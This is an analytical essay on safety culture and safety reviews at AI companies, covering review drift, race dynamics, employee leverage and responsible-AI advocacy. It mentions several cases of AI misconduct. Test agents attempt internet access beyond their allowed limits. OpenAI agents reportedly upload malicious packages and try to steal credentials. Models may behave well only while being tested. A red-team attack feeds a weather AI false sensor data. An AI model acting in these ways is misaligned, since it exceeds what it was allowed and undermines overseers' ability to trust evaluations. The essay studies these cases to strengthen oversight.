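Vaughan found a repeated sequence in which engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, decided that the risk was acceptable and recorded their reasons. The shuttle then flew and came back. The next time they saw the problem, they had a precedent for accepting it, so a slightly worse result looked like a small step from a known condition. She thought managers had conformed to a culture in which each decision looked reasonable, partly because the warnings arrived one at a time and were often weak or ambiguous. She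 rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives.

An AI company might start with a rule that no agent may try to reach the internet during a test. One model tries once in 10,000 runs. The team finds that the model was looking for a piece of software and records the attempt as low risk. The next model tries four times, which the team describes as "consistent with the previous model". Two models later, there are 30 attempts, and the limit has risen from zero to 50 even though everyone has filled in the forms.

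A disputed case in 2026 shows why it matters how companies label incidents. According to The Nation, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of software code, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached the site but called their actions "benign". It may have been right about the harm. But unless a company has written down in advance what would not count as benign, staff can apply the word a little more broadly after each incident.

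Insiders can watch for pass marks that change after the results are known, and for a growing list of "known issues" that nobody is fixing. The remedy is to set the pass mark before the test and give every accepted risk an expiry date. It also helps if someone from another team plots all the results against the original standard, since the trend is easy to miss when each report compares a model only with the previous one.

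### Why prevention gets little credit

A team can lose its ability to do good reviews even if it never lowers its standards. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explained how in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining and improving it.

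A team that falls behind can work harder, which raises output immediately, or spend time on improvement, which lowers output at first but raises it later. Under pressure, managers usually want the immediate gain, and the easiest way to get it is to take hours away from improvement.

Suppose a review team has 100 working hours a week. It spends 80 on reviews and 20 on maintaining its test software, and each review takes ten hours, so it completes eight a week. Management asks for ten. The team stops the maintenance, spends all 100 hours on reviews and meets the target at once. But the software falls out of date, and each month a review takes 5% longer. After five months the team completes fewer than eight reviews a week, even though it still spends all its time on them. If it then resumes 20 hours of maintenance a week, its output will at first fall to about six. The manager who allows this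 drop will look worse than the one who caused the problem, and the next manager may get the credit for the recovery.

Repenning and Sterman called this the capability trap. They described how DuPont, the chemicals company, cut planned maintenance to save money. More machines then broke down, and the repairs took up the time that mechanics needed for planned work. DuPont ended up spending more on maintenance than the leading companies in its industry, while its plants ran less of the time.

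When managers apply pressure, they can see output rise but not the maintenance that people skipped to achieve it, so they often conclude that the team had been slacking and apply more pressure. Successful prevention is also invisible. Everyone can thank the engineer who works all weekend to contain an incident, but a tester who prevented one may have nothing to show for it.

The early signs are a falling share of hours spent on improvement, test tools that nobody has updated, and praise that goes mostly to people who handle emergencies. A company can escape the trap by protecting some hours from urgent work and telling managers in advance to expect a temporary drop in output. A log of what each review changed would also help, because it would let people see some of what prevention achieves.

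### When a commitment depends on what rivals do

A company that avoids all these problems may still give up a review because it expects its competitors to do so. Suppose two companies each hold a costly review before every release. If both keep the review, each gains $3 million by avoiding accidents. If only one drops it, that company gains $2 million by launching earlier, while the other still gains $3 million by avoiding accidents but loses $5 million in customers and investment, leaving it $2 million worse off. If both drop it, neither gains anything.

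If its rival keeps the review, each company earns more by keeping its own ($3 million) than by dropping it ($2 million). But if the rival drops it, each does better to drop it too. A company that thinks its rival will keep the review with probability p expects to earn 5p − 2 million dollars by keeping its own and 2p million by dropping it, so it should keep the review only if p is above two-thirds. Even a false rumour that the rival has cut its testing could bring p below that level.

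Trust alone cannot always preserve the review. If launching first were worth $4 million instead of $2 million, each company would do better to drop the review whatever the other did.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They found that the danger could increase when there were more competitors, when the competitors were more hostile to each other, and when they knew more about each other's capabilities. This suggests that companies should share evidence about their safeguards, but not necessarily how far ahead they are.

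Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards after a rival's release. The Nation reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" when he resigned from Anthropic. His accusation is evidence of how one insider saw the race, but it does not show which tests the race affected.

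Insiders may first notice this mechanism when people in review meetings start asking "what are the others doing?" instead of "is this safe?", or when testing starts to be scheduled around a competitor's launch date. Outside inspections of every company could interrupt it by replacing rumours with evidence, and so could a law that made the review compulsory for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes a promise to "self-police" that six companies made at the White House. That promise does less because each company still has to take its rivals' word for it.

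Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development. Tom's Hardware reports that he called the concerns a distraction, said unsafe labs should shut down and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they may face. Liability could help, since it makes an accident more expensive for a company whatever its rivals do, but it works poorly for harms too large for the company to pay for.

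### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson's Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (3 October 2026) describes several of these pressures at OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helping to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseeing the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

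Robinson blamed a culture of confidence. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", and that the company is not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

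Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he argued that this approach inherently allows failures, which could become more serious as models improve. He wanted AI companies to have the layers of protection that nuclear plants and busy airports use to stop one human error from becoming a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he also warned that models may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. If so, clean test results would be even less reassuring than the 20 clean releases.

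Robinson said that companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields and that, before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

He wrote that he could have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture. However, he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on Business Insider. This closely resembles the capability trap, with urgent reviews using up the time people needed to improve how they did them.

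OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The pauses of August and September support that reply by showing that OpenAI can stop after a serious warning, but Robinson's complaint was about how it works the rest of the time.

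This is one insider's account. Robinson saw many launches and knew the reports well, which makes him a good witness to the pace of the work, but he had also left in protest and wanted to increase outside pressure on the company. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Before he left, he had been less certain. In September he wrote that things at OpenAI were "changing significantly by the day" but that he did not know if this was fast enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

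Other people who left AI companies in 2026 described similar pressures. Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, formerly of Anthropic, had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, feared that the advertising business would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her prediction was about advertising promises, so it applies to safety reviews only by analogy. People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative of these companies' employees.

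Iterative deployment is reasonable to defend because no laboratory can predict everything that millions of users will try, and early failures can provide the near-miss data that managers need. But it works only if the failures stay small, someone notices them and the company changes what it does in response. Robinson doubts that the failures will stay small, and Cotra doubts that people will always notice them.

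### When a lighter review is better

Some reviews should be cut back. A review that lasts more than a year, like the one described to Hadley and colleagues, keeps patients waiting for the benefits of any tool that works. People may also avoid a review because it is slow, for example by describing a major change as a minor one.

A review may also achieve little because people complete it without checking anything carefully. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that deaths at 101 hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks,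 or their hospitals may have had less room to improve. Either way, a manager couldn't assume that the checklist was saving lives just because it had done so elsewhere.

It is harder to judge whether a second check merely duplicates the first. Suppose two independent checks each catch 90% of problems. Out of 100 problems, the first catches 90 and the second catches nine of the remaining ten, so only one gets through. Without the second check, ten would get through, but a manager who sees it catch only nine might decide that it adds little. If both checks use the same test questions, though, they will probably miss the same problems, and the second may be a waste of time. Planting errors, as in the invented hospital case, would show whether the second check catches problems that the first misses.

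An organisation can also test a shorter review directly. After the short review, a separate team does the full review on a random sample of releases, without seeing the first result, and counts the problems the short one missed. If the short review misses a serious problem in 5% of releases, about 60 of these comparisons would very probably reveal at least one such miss. That is far fewer than the 300 releases needed to rule out a 1% accident risk from the accident record alone. The full review has to finish before release whenever a missed problem could cause severe harm.

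A review's history can also help distinguish useful streamlining from drift. Useful streamlining should sometimes make a check stricter, and some of the time it saves should go into other safety work. Under drift, nearly every change makes the review easier to pass, and the changes tend to come just before a launch. Anthropic's move to less frequent assessments in 2024 could be either. It was an improvement if the new assessments found serious problems that the earlier, quicker ones had missed, and no dangerous new ability went unnoticed in the longer gaps between them.

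## What gives an employee or a safety team clout?

A tester who notices that a review is weakening needs clout to get someone to strengthen it, and her clout may have little to do with her job title. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Power as the other side's dependence

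The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

Suppose a company badly wants to finish training a model and only one engineer knows how. If it hires a second who also knows how, the first loses much of her power, even though she is as skilled as before, because the company no longer depends on her alone. Emerson therefore thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. The engineer may be able to delay a training run but have little power over the legal department.

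He identified four ways in which the weaker side can reduce an imbalance. Either side can be the weaker one.

| What the weaker side does | A company that depends on one engineer | An employee who depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the thing less | Cancels the project that needs her | Stops caring about promotion |
| Finds another source | Trains a second engineer | Gets a job offer elsewhere |
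| Makes the other side want more from it | Gives her a title and shares | Earns a reputation the company wants to keep |
| Cuts off the other side's alternatives | Agrees with rivals not to hire her, which is often illegal | Makes the demand jointly with colleagues |

The last row matters most for employees, because a large company can replace one person who threatens to leave but not most of its workforce at once.

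Emerson saw authority as a limited kind of power that depends on other people's support. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers accept the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer. The right to make a decision likewise works only while enough people are willing to carry it out.

### What makes a team hard to ignore

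*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) proposes that a department gains power by coping with an uncertainty that affects other departments, by being central to their work and by being hard to replace. One of its examples, quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, is an engineering unit that quickly repairs breakdowns in several production lines.

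An AI safety team deals with the serious uncertainty of whether a model is dangerous. But the team isn't central to the release decision if the company can release the model without its report. A rule forbidding release without the report makes the team central, so much of its clout may come from having that rule in the safety framework. The company could still replace the team if the rule let it accept the same report from a contractor or an automated test.

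Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that his group got clear results in small breweries and packaging factories, where the departments were easy to compare. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Understanding Society's *Power within organizations* (2012) reports that research departments were not especially powerful in companies whose technical problems were unpredictable, contrary to what the sociologist Charles Perrow had expected. A safety team therefore can't count on influence just because its problem is hard and important.

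Someone also has to decide which uncertainties matter. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* found that executives had more power if they dealt with their industry's main demand. If AI companies see speed as that demand, people who speed up training should gain influence. Security and safety staff should also gain some after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. This is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 eight days after a training incident.

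### Information, access, reputation and allies

People near the bottom of an organisation can have more influence than the organisation chart suggests. David Mechanic studied secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, and attributed their influence to control over people, information and equipment. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) followed a gatekeeper who filtered what decision-makers heard about an innovation, and found that uncertainty gave the gatekeeper more room to filter. An AI release can offer the same opportunity, since few executives have time to read the raw test results.

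Astley and Sachdeva (1984), in *Structural Sources of Intraorganizational Power*, grouped the sources of power into formal authority, control of resources and a central place in a network. These can conflict, as when a manager has the right to approve a test but depends on a junior colleague to explain it. *Perceptions of Organizational Authority* (1962) similarly distinguished the authority of a position from authority that comes from competence, and the two often compete.

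Competence gives someone clout only if others know about it. An evaluator whose last five warnings all proved right may get a launch delayed with one message, while an equally able colleague with three recent false alarms may not. Access to leaders helps because they hear a concern before several managers have softened it. Allies help most when they control something the advocate doesn't, and advocates usually win them over by ordinary persuasion.

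### Three people at an invented company

Suppose a frontier AI company is training a new model and plans to release it in two months. Three of its employees are worried about the model.

Suppose a training engineer is one of two people who can restart a training run when it fails, and each idle day costs $2 million. If she says she needs two days to understand some strange behaviour before restarting, she will probably get them. She can also influence the training schedule and who joins her team, but she has no say in how dangerous a model the company may release, and the company will need her less once training ends. Her manager could remove most of her power without changing her title or salary by having her write down the restart procedure and teach it to three colleagues.

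The second is a safety evaluator who tests the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. He can't block or delay a release, but he sees the results first and writes the four-page summary that the release committee reads. If he puts an alarming result on the first page, the committee will find it hard to say later that it didn't know. He can influence whether it asks for deeper tests or stronger safeguards. If a reorganisation moved him into the product department, the head of that department would edit his summary, and the committee might never see his warning even though he was running the same tests.

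The third is a compliance officer who reports to the board. She can speak to directors without the chief executive present, and the company can't file a legally required risk report until she signs it. She can delay the filing, put a disputed release on the board's agenda and demand the evaluator's unedited summary. But she learns about most problems only if somebody tells her. If the company made her report to its top lawyer, who reports to the chief executive, she could keep the same written duties but lose her direct route to the board.

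The evaluator, the officer and the engineer are much stronger together. The evaluator can show the officer the result, the officer can get directors to ask about it, and the engineer can hold the run until they have an answer. But the engineer has clout because she is hard to replace, and she could just as easily use it to get rid of a safety check that slows the run.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

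OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* notes that the directors could hire, evaluate and dismiss the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was a director and had been thinking about removing Sam Altman, the chief executive, for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled 52 pages of evidence. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

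On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors fired Altman. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*) and gave the staff little further explanation. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch.

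Murati later testified that Altman had undermined her and was at times deceptive. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to take in Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other employees through a new subsidiary. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to go there unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever also signed, said he regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman. The remaining directors had also met Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but it never happened. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About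 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following the employees' protests. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Emerson's account fits these events well. The directors needed people to run the company, while the staff could leave together and work elsewhere under the leader they wanted. Anthropic might have supplied new managers, but it couldn't have replaced most of the workforce within days. The board kept its legal authority throughout, but could no longer use it without destroying the company.

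The employees who signed the letter defeated the board, which had the formal power to restrain the chief executive. The letter does not show that most employees opposed oversight. Many trusted Altman, and the board had told them very little. They also stood to lose money, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares, and some may have signed because their colleagues did.

The directors' stated complaint was about candour rather than a particular safety review, but a board that doesn't know what is happening can't oversee safety. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reports. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board. When asked in court about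 the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

This testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not rule on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

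The staff could have used the same power to protect the board. If most of them had refused to work for anyone who defied it, Microsoft would have had few people to hire and Altman little to bargain with. Employees have since organised to push for caution. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

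### Ten people on the inside

Most safety advocates don't have the majority of the company behind them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagined a company in a hurry that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend) seriously. Ten employees do, and Shlegeris asked what such a small group could achieve. They have little political capital, but the company lets people start projects without much permission.

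Shlegeris argued that the ten could reduce the risk substantially if they chose their projects carefully. Their measures would have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures would also have to create almost no work for anyone else, because the company would reverse anything that slowed other teams down. The ten could do complicated work if they kept the complexity within their own team. In effect, the company would keep them because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone.

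He also thought outsiders could make the ten employees more effective. Far more people worry about these risks outside such a company than inside it, so researchers elsewhere could develop measures that the ten could adopt with little effort. He concluded that every major developer should have at least a few such employees.

Several people who replied thought he had overrated their influence. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that almost anything useful affects someone else's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting somebody. A defender of the proposal replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

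They also disagreed about what share of the company's computing power the group would get. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1%. Shlegeris had chosen 3% because some safety projects would also be useful to the company for other reasons, so the group could ask for more. Shah guessed 0.3%, reasoning that such a company would value the group's work less than other research. Another objection to 3% was that it would probably be more computing power than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withdrawn, since that promise covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But Shah thought the group could still do useful work with 0.3%, so their main disagreement was about whether other teams would cooperate.

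A third problem is that the proposal's success may depend on who the ten are. Shah doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, and a defender of the proposal agreed that some of them would need unusual "hustle and political savvy". Managers might also stop hiring people worried about misalignment if they decide that such people cause trouble.

The argument is plausible for small improvements that nobody important opposes. It is much weaker for safety reviews, because a review that can delay a release is bound to interfere with somebody's plans. The ten might build a better test, but they would need a decision right or stronger allies to make the company wait for the result.

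### When a company closes a team or cuts people off

Safety staff can lose influence because they no longer hear what is going on. Someone replying to Shlegeris warned that companies might divide staff into silos, so that a safety team could no longer check risky work itself and would have to ask a person in each department to do it. Shah thought this could happen without anyone planning it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people unless somebody works to improve it.

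Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she left at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reports. She also criticised OpenAI for releasing test versions of ChatGPT in India through its partnership with Microsoft without initial safety or board approval. In her view this showed that the company wasn't upholding its safety processes.

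When a company closes a team, its members may keep their jobs but lose the meetings and contacts through which they heard about launches. This would leave them less able to catch a missed approval like the one in India, though that is an inference, and Campbell is not known to have said it about the case. Her account is first-hand, but Musk's lawyers called her as a witness because it helped their side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that all three witnesses that day suggested OpenAI was failing its mission.

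Access to leaders may not protect people either. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who seemed to have information, connections and scarce expertise. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and believed senior people supported it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting.

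OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. These accounts don't establish who is right or whether OpenAI punished the three for raising safety concerns, but they show how much informal access depends on leaders' continuing trust. A written right to contact the board or an outside evaluator would have made it clearer to both sides what was allowed.

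### Shares, a stock-market listing and automated research

Shares can make employees more dependent on their company. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $10 million that she can't yet sell, and thinks a six-month delay would cut their value by a fifth. Arguing for the delay could cost her $2 million. Once she has sold the shares, she can afford to argue or leave. Whether shares discourage employees from speaking up therefore probably depends mostly on when they can sell. In an extreme case, CNA reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, two years after he had left to found his own company.

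In May 2026 OpenAI was planning to list its shares on the stock market later that year, according to Gold and Delouya. A listing would probably change staff leverage, though this too is inference. Employees could sell shares more easily, so they would lose less money by leaving. A public threat by many of them to resign would immediately lower the share price, so executives might give way sooner. But directors would also face more pressure from investors to avoid delays, and staff who owned shares would see each day how much bad news had cost them.

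Automation could weaken the kind of mass resignation threat that brought Altman back. A company that needs 1,000 researchers can't easily survive losing 600, but if AI does enough of the research for 100 people to keep the company going, its leaders need the loyalty of only those 100. One reply to Shlegeris described a scenario in which a company uses automation to run a secret project with a tiny trusted group, perhaps because its leaders fear leaks. Safety staff outside that group might not know what to object to.

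Automating research could instead give more clout to the people who check the AI's work. If only a few employees can tell whether automated research is sound, and the company can't use the results without their approval, those employees become harder to replace. They would lose that advantage if the company let another AI do the checking.

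## How do internal advocates win support for safety work, and what does it cost them?

Most employees who press for safety can't block a release, so they have to persuade the people who can. Management researchers call this issue selling, which means getting senior people to notice a problem and treat it as the organisation's business. In *Moves That Matter* (2001), Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and colleagues asked managers at a hospital how they had done this. The managers thought about how to present an issue, whom to involve and when to raise it. To make these choices well, they had to know what their leaders were trying to achieve, who would lose from a change and what sort of argument people there took seriously.

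### What advocates say to product teams

In *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) studied the same skill among people who press for responsible AI. They interviewed 22 self-described advocates, 20 of them at large multinational technology companies. Eight had the work in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and eight raised problems they came across while doing other jobs. Sixteen worked at the same company as Passi and Vorvoreanu, who list Microsoft as their employer. These sixteen may have spoken more frankly to researchers they knew, but their numbers mean that the findings mostly describe one company. However, the six interviewees from elsewhere told very similar stories.

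The advocates described five obstacles and 14 ways round them.

| Obstacle | What advocates do about it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about RAI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real or personal examples; adapt the message to the audience |
| They don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policy; build on what the team already believes |
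| They see advocates as opponents | Take a partner's tone; stress shared goals; avoid RAI vocabulary; talk through scenarios |
| Nobody is sure whether the product has a problem | Ask people with different expertise; put the concern in a short, concrete form |
| Nobody is sure how to fix it | Accept small gains; draw on a network of other advocates |

Many of these strategies link safety to something the listener already wants or does. When product teams saw responsible AI (RAI) as extra work, one advocate would point out that a team had already taken an RAI measure by deciding not to run AI on confidential emails, which protected people's privacy. The next request would then seem like an extension of what the team was already doing.

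Another advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, each rating one part of the company's responsible AI work as "crawl", "walk" or "run". Every row was red and said "crawl". When the executives asked for "walk", the advocate had a timeline and a headcount ready. The discussion had moved from whether the company cared enough to how much to budget, a question executives deal with every week.

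Advocates also used written policy where their company had one. One described a review committee with a minimum standard that products had to meet before shipping. But many preferred not to quote the rules if another approach might work. One advocate compared policy to a hammer, which you could swing at everything or use to tap a nail until it stuck, hoping someone else would drive it in. This gentler approach probably works partly because everyone knows the policy exists. An equally tactful advocate at a company without such a policy has less to fall back on when a team says no.

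Advocates need to persuade some people they will never meet. One interviewee said that raising a failure in the right meetings wasn't enough, because a sympathetic manager needs something to take to the next meeting. It could be a single page, a few slides or a recording, as long as it set out the problem and a proposal. Another interviewee would spend an afternoon writing a page for one team, because people sent to the company's general guidance came back with questions. A written page also gives every reader the same warning.

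Several advocates avoided the vocabulary of their own field. One talked to the product team about good design for users and seldom mentioned responsible AI. Another dropped the usual terms whenever people began to argue about them, and instead asked the team to imagine that three particular things had gone wrong a year from now and to consider how it could have made them less likely.

If an advocate tactfully presents every concern as a matter of good design, the product team may not realise that it is turning down a safety request, and the minutes won't show that anyone made one. This matters most when the safer version of a product is also slower or less popular.

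Careful wording doesn't always win support. One advocate, early in their career, worked with managers on a presentation for an executive and built it around what customers cared about. The executive took the presentation as a claim that the company's technology was racist and kept coming back to that.

Nobody knows which of the 14 strategies work best. Duran and colleagues recorded what advocates said they did, but did not count changed products or compare teams that heard different arguments. They leave effectiveness to future studies. People who tried the same strategies and gave up are also less likely to volunteer for an interview as an advocate.

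### When colleagues agree and nothing changes

Advocates can persuade their colleagues and still be overruled to meet a launch date. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on ethics at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and other events. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had little authority to require changes and had to build support person by person.

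Most product teams liked the idea of responsible AI and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and had to meet launch dates set by executives. Advice could change a product's direction while the team was still designing it, but teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when it meant rushed work or a delay.

The companies also rewarded staff for measurable results. One intern, whose company made its money from user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The people who wanted growth did not have to prove that it was harmless, so they got their way whenever the evidence was unclear.

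Frequent reorganisations were the third obstacle, because advocates depend heavily on people they know. The same intern had three bosses in three months. An advocate may spend half a year gaining a product manager's trust before somebody else takes over the job.

Some managers did not engage with fairness teams enough to disagree with them. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well run and fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

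*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes a more open conflict. The study interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its failures before someone else does, or who worked closely with red teamers. Eleven said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. Serious problems found at that stage are expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the attackers should let the blue team, the defenders, win.

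Another tester worked on a weather-forecasting system. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI and made it report disasters that hadn't happened. Managers first thought the invented disasters might be useful for social media promotion. Once they understood what the attack implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The testers had given a vivid, concrete example, as issue sellers are supposed to, but it backfired because it showed that the product needed rebuilding.

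External rules gave some testers support, but a company can treat the legal minimum as the goal. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on AI safety but would aim to be second worst, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) reported in *It's about power* that even relatively powerful software engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they felt their own position was insecure and partly because of what their organisations rewarded. The study draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents, and covers worries about military work and privacy as well as AI. The researchers concluded that engineers need power to act on problems, including collective power, as well as help in spotting them.

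### What makes advocacy easier

Rules, budgets and job descriptions can replace some of the charm that advocates otherwise need to win support. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about what helped or hindered them. Most said their organisations acted only after bad publicity or pressure from a regulator. Advocates used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a product. One collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with key people.

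A few organisations made named teams responsible throughout a product's life, rewarded staff for looking into possible problems, had a way to take concerns to management, or ran internal review boards. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch, and the company set up a full-time team only because of what they found. This is some of the better evidence that advocates without authority can change an organisation, although it comes from the advocates themselves and nobody knows how many similar investigations changed nothing.

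Rakova and colleagues then asked 13 groups at a machine-learning conference to fix an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at different levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto an AI system, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and nobody tested the idea. Still, the proposal is telling because these people spend much of their time persuading others, and a veto would let them stop a project without having to do so.

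An alternative is to let engineers find their own reasons for safety work. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop that Simon Jarvers held in November 2025 at a start-up where he was the AI governance officer. The company makes software for training and supporting industrial workers. Seven developers and a product owner went through 14 requirements of the European Union's AI Act, wrote down what they already did and ranked their ideas by effort and value. Jarvers got the time by adding the workshop to a two-day planning meeting the company had already arranged.

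The developers' reactions fell into three groups:

- They wanted some of the requirements anyway. The law asks for automatic records of what a system does, and the team already wanted such records to trace errors that customers reported. One tool served both purposes.
- They already met others. An audit confirmed that the product told users when they were dealing with AI, so they only had to write this down.
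- They saw little point in the rest, including technical documentation and a formal process for managing risk. Developers called the benefit of the documentation, beyond compliance, "negligible".

Jarvers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the project software the developers already used. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed less like a necessary evil. But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

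Developers gave low marks to the third group of requirements, which mainly helps auditors and regulators check a system. That is a serious problem for any advocate who presents safety as product quality, because safety reviewers need this kind of evidence to avoid relying on the developers' word. The product-quality argument is likely to win support for the safety work that developers would have valued anyway, but an advocate will probably need a rule requiring the rest.

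The study covered one small company that had already chosen to prepare for rules that did not yet bind its products. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for only eight weeks, and Jarvers had a professional interest in its success, though an outsider helped run the workshop and Papakyriakopoulos did not work for the company. But they tried an intervention and observed what people did next, which they could not have done through interviews alone.

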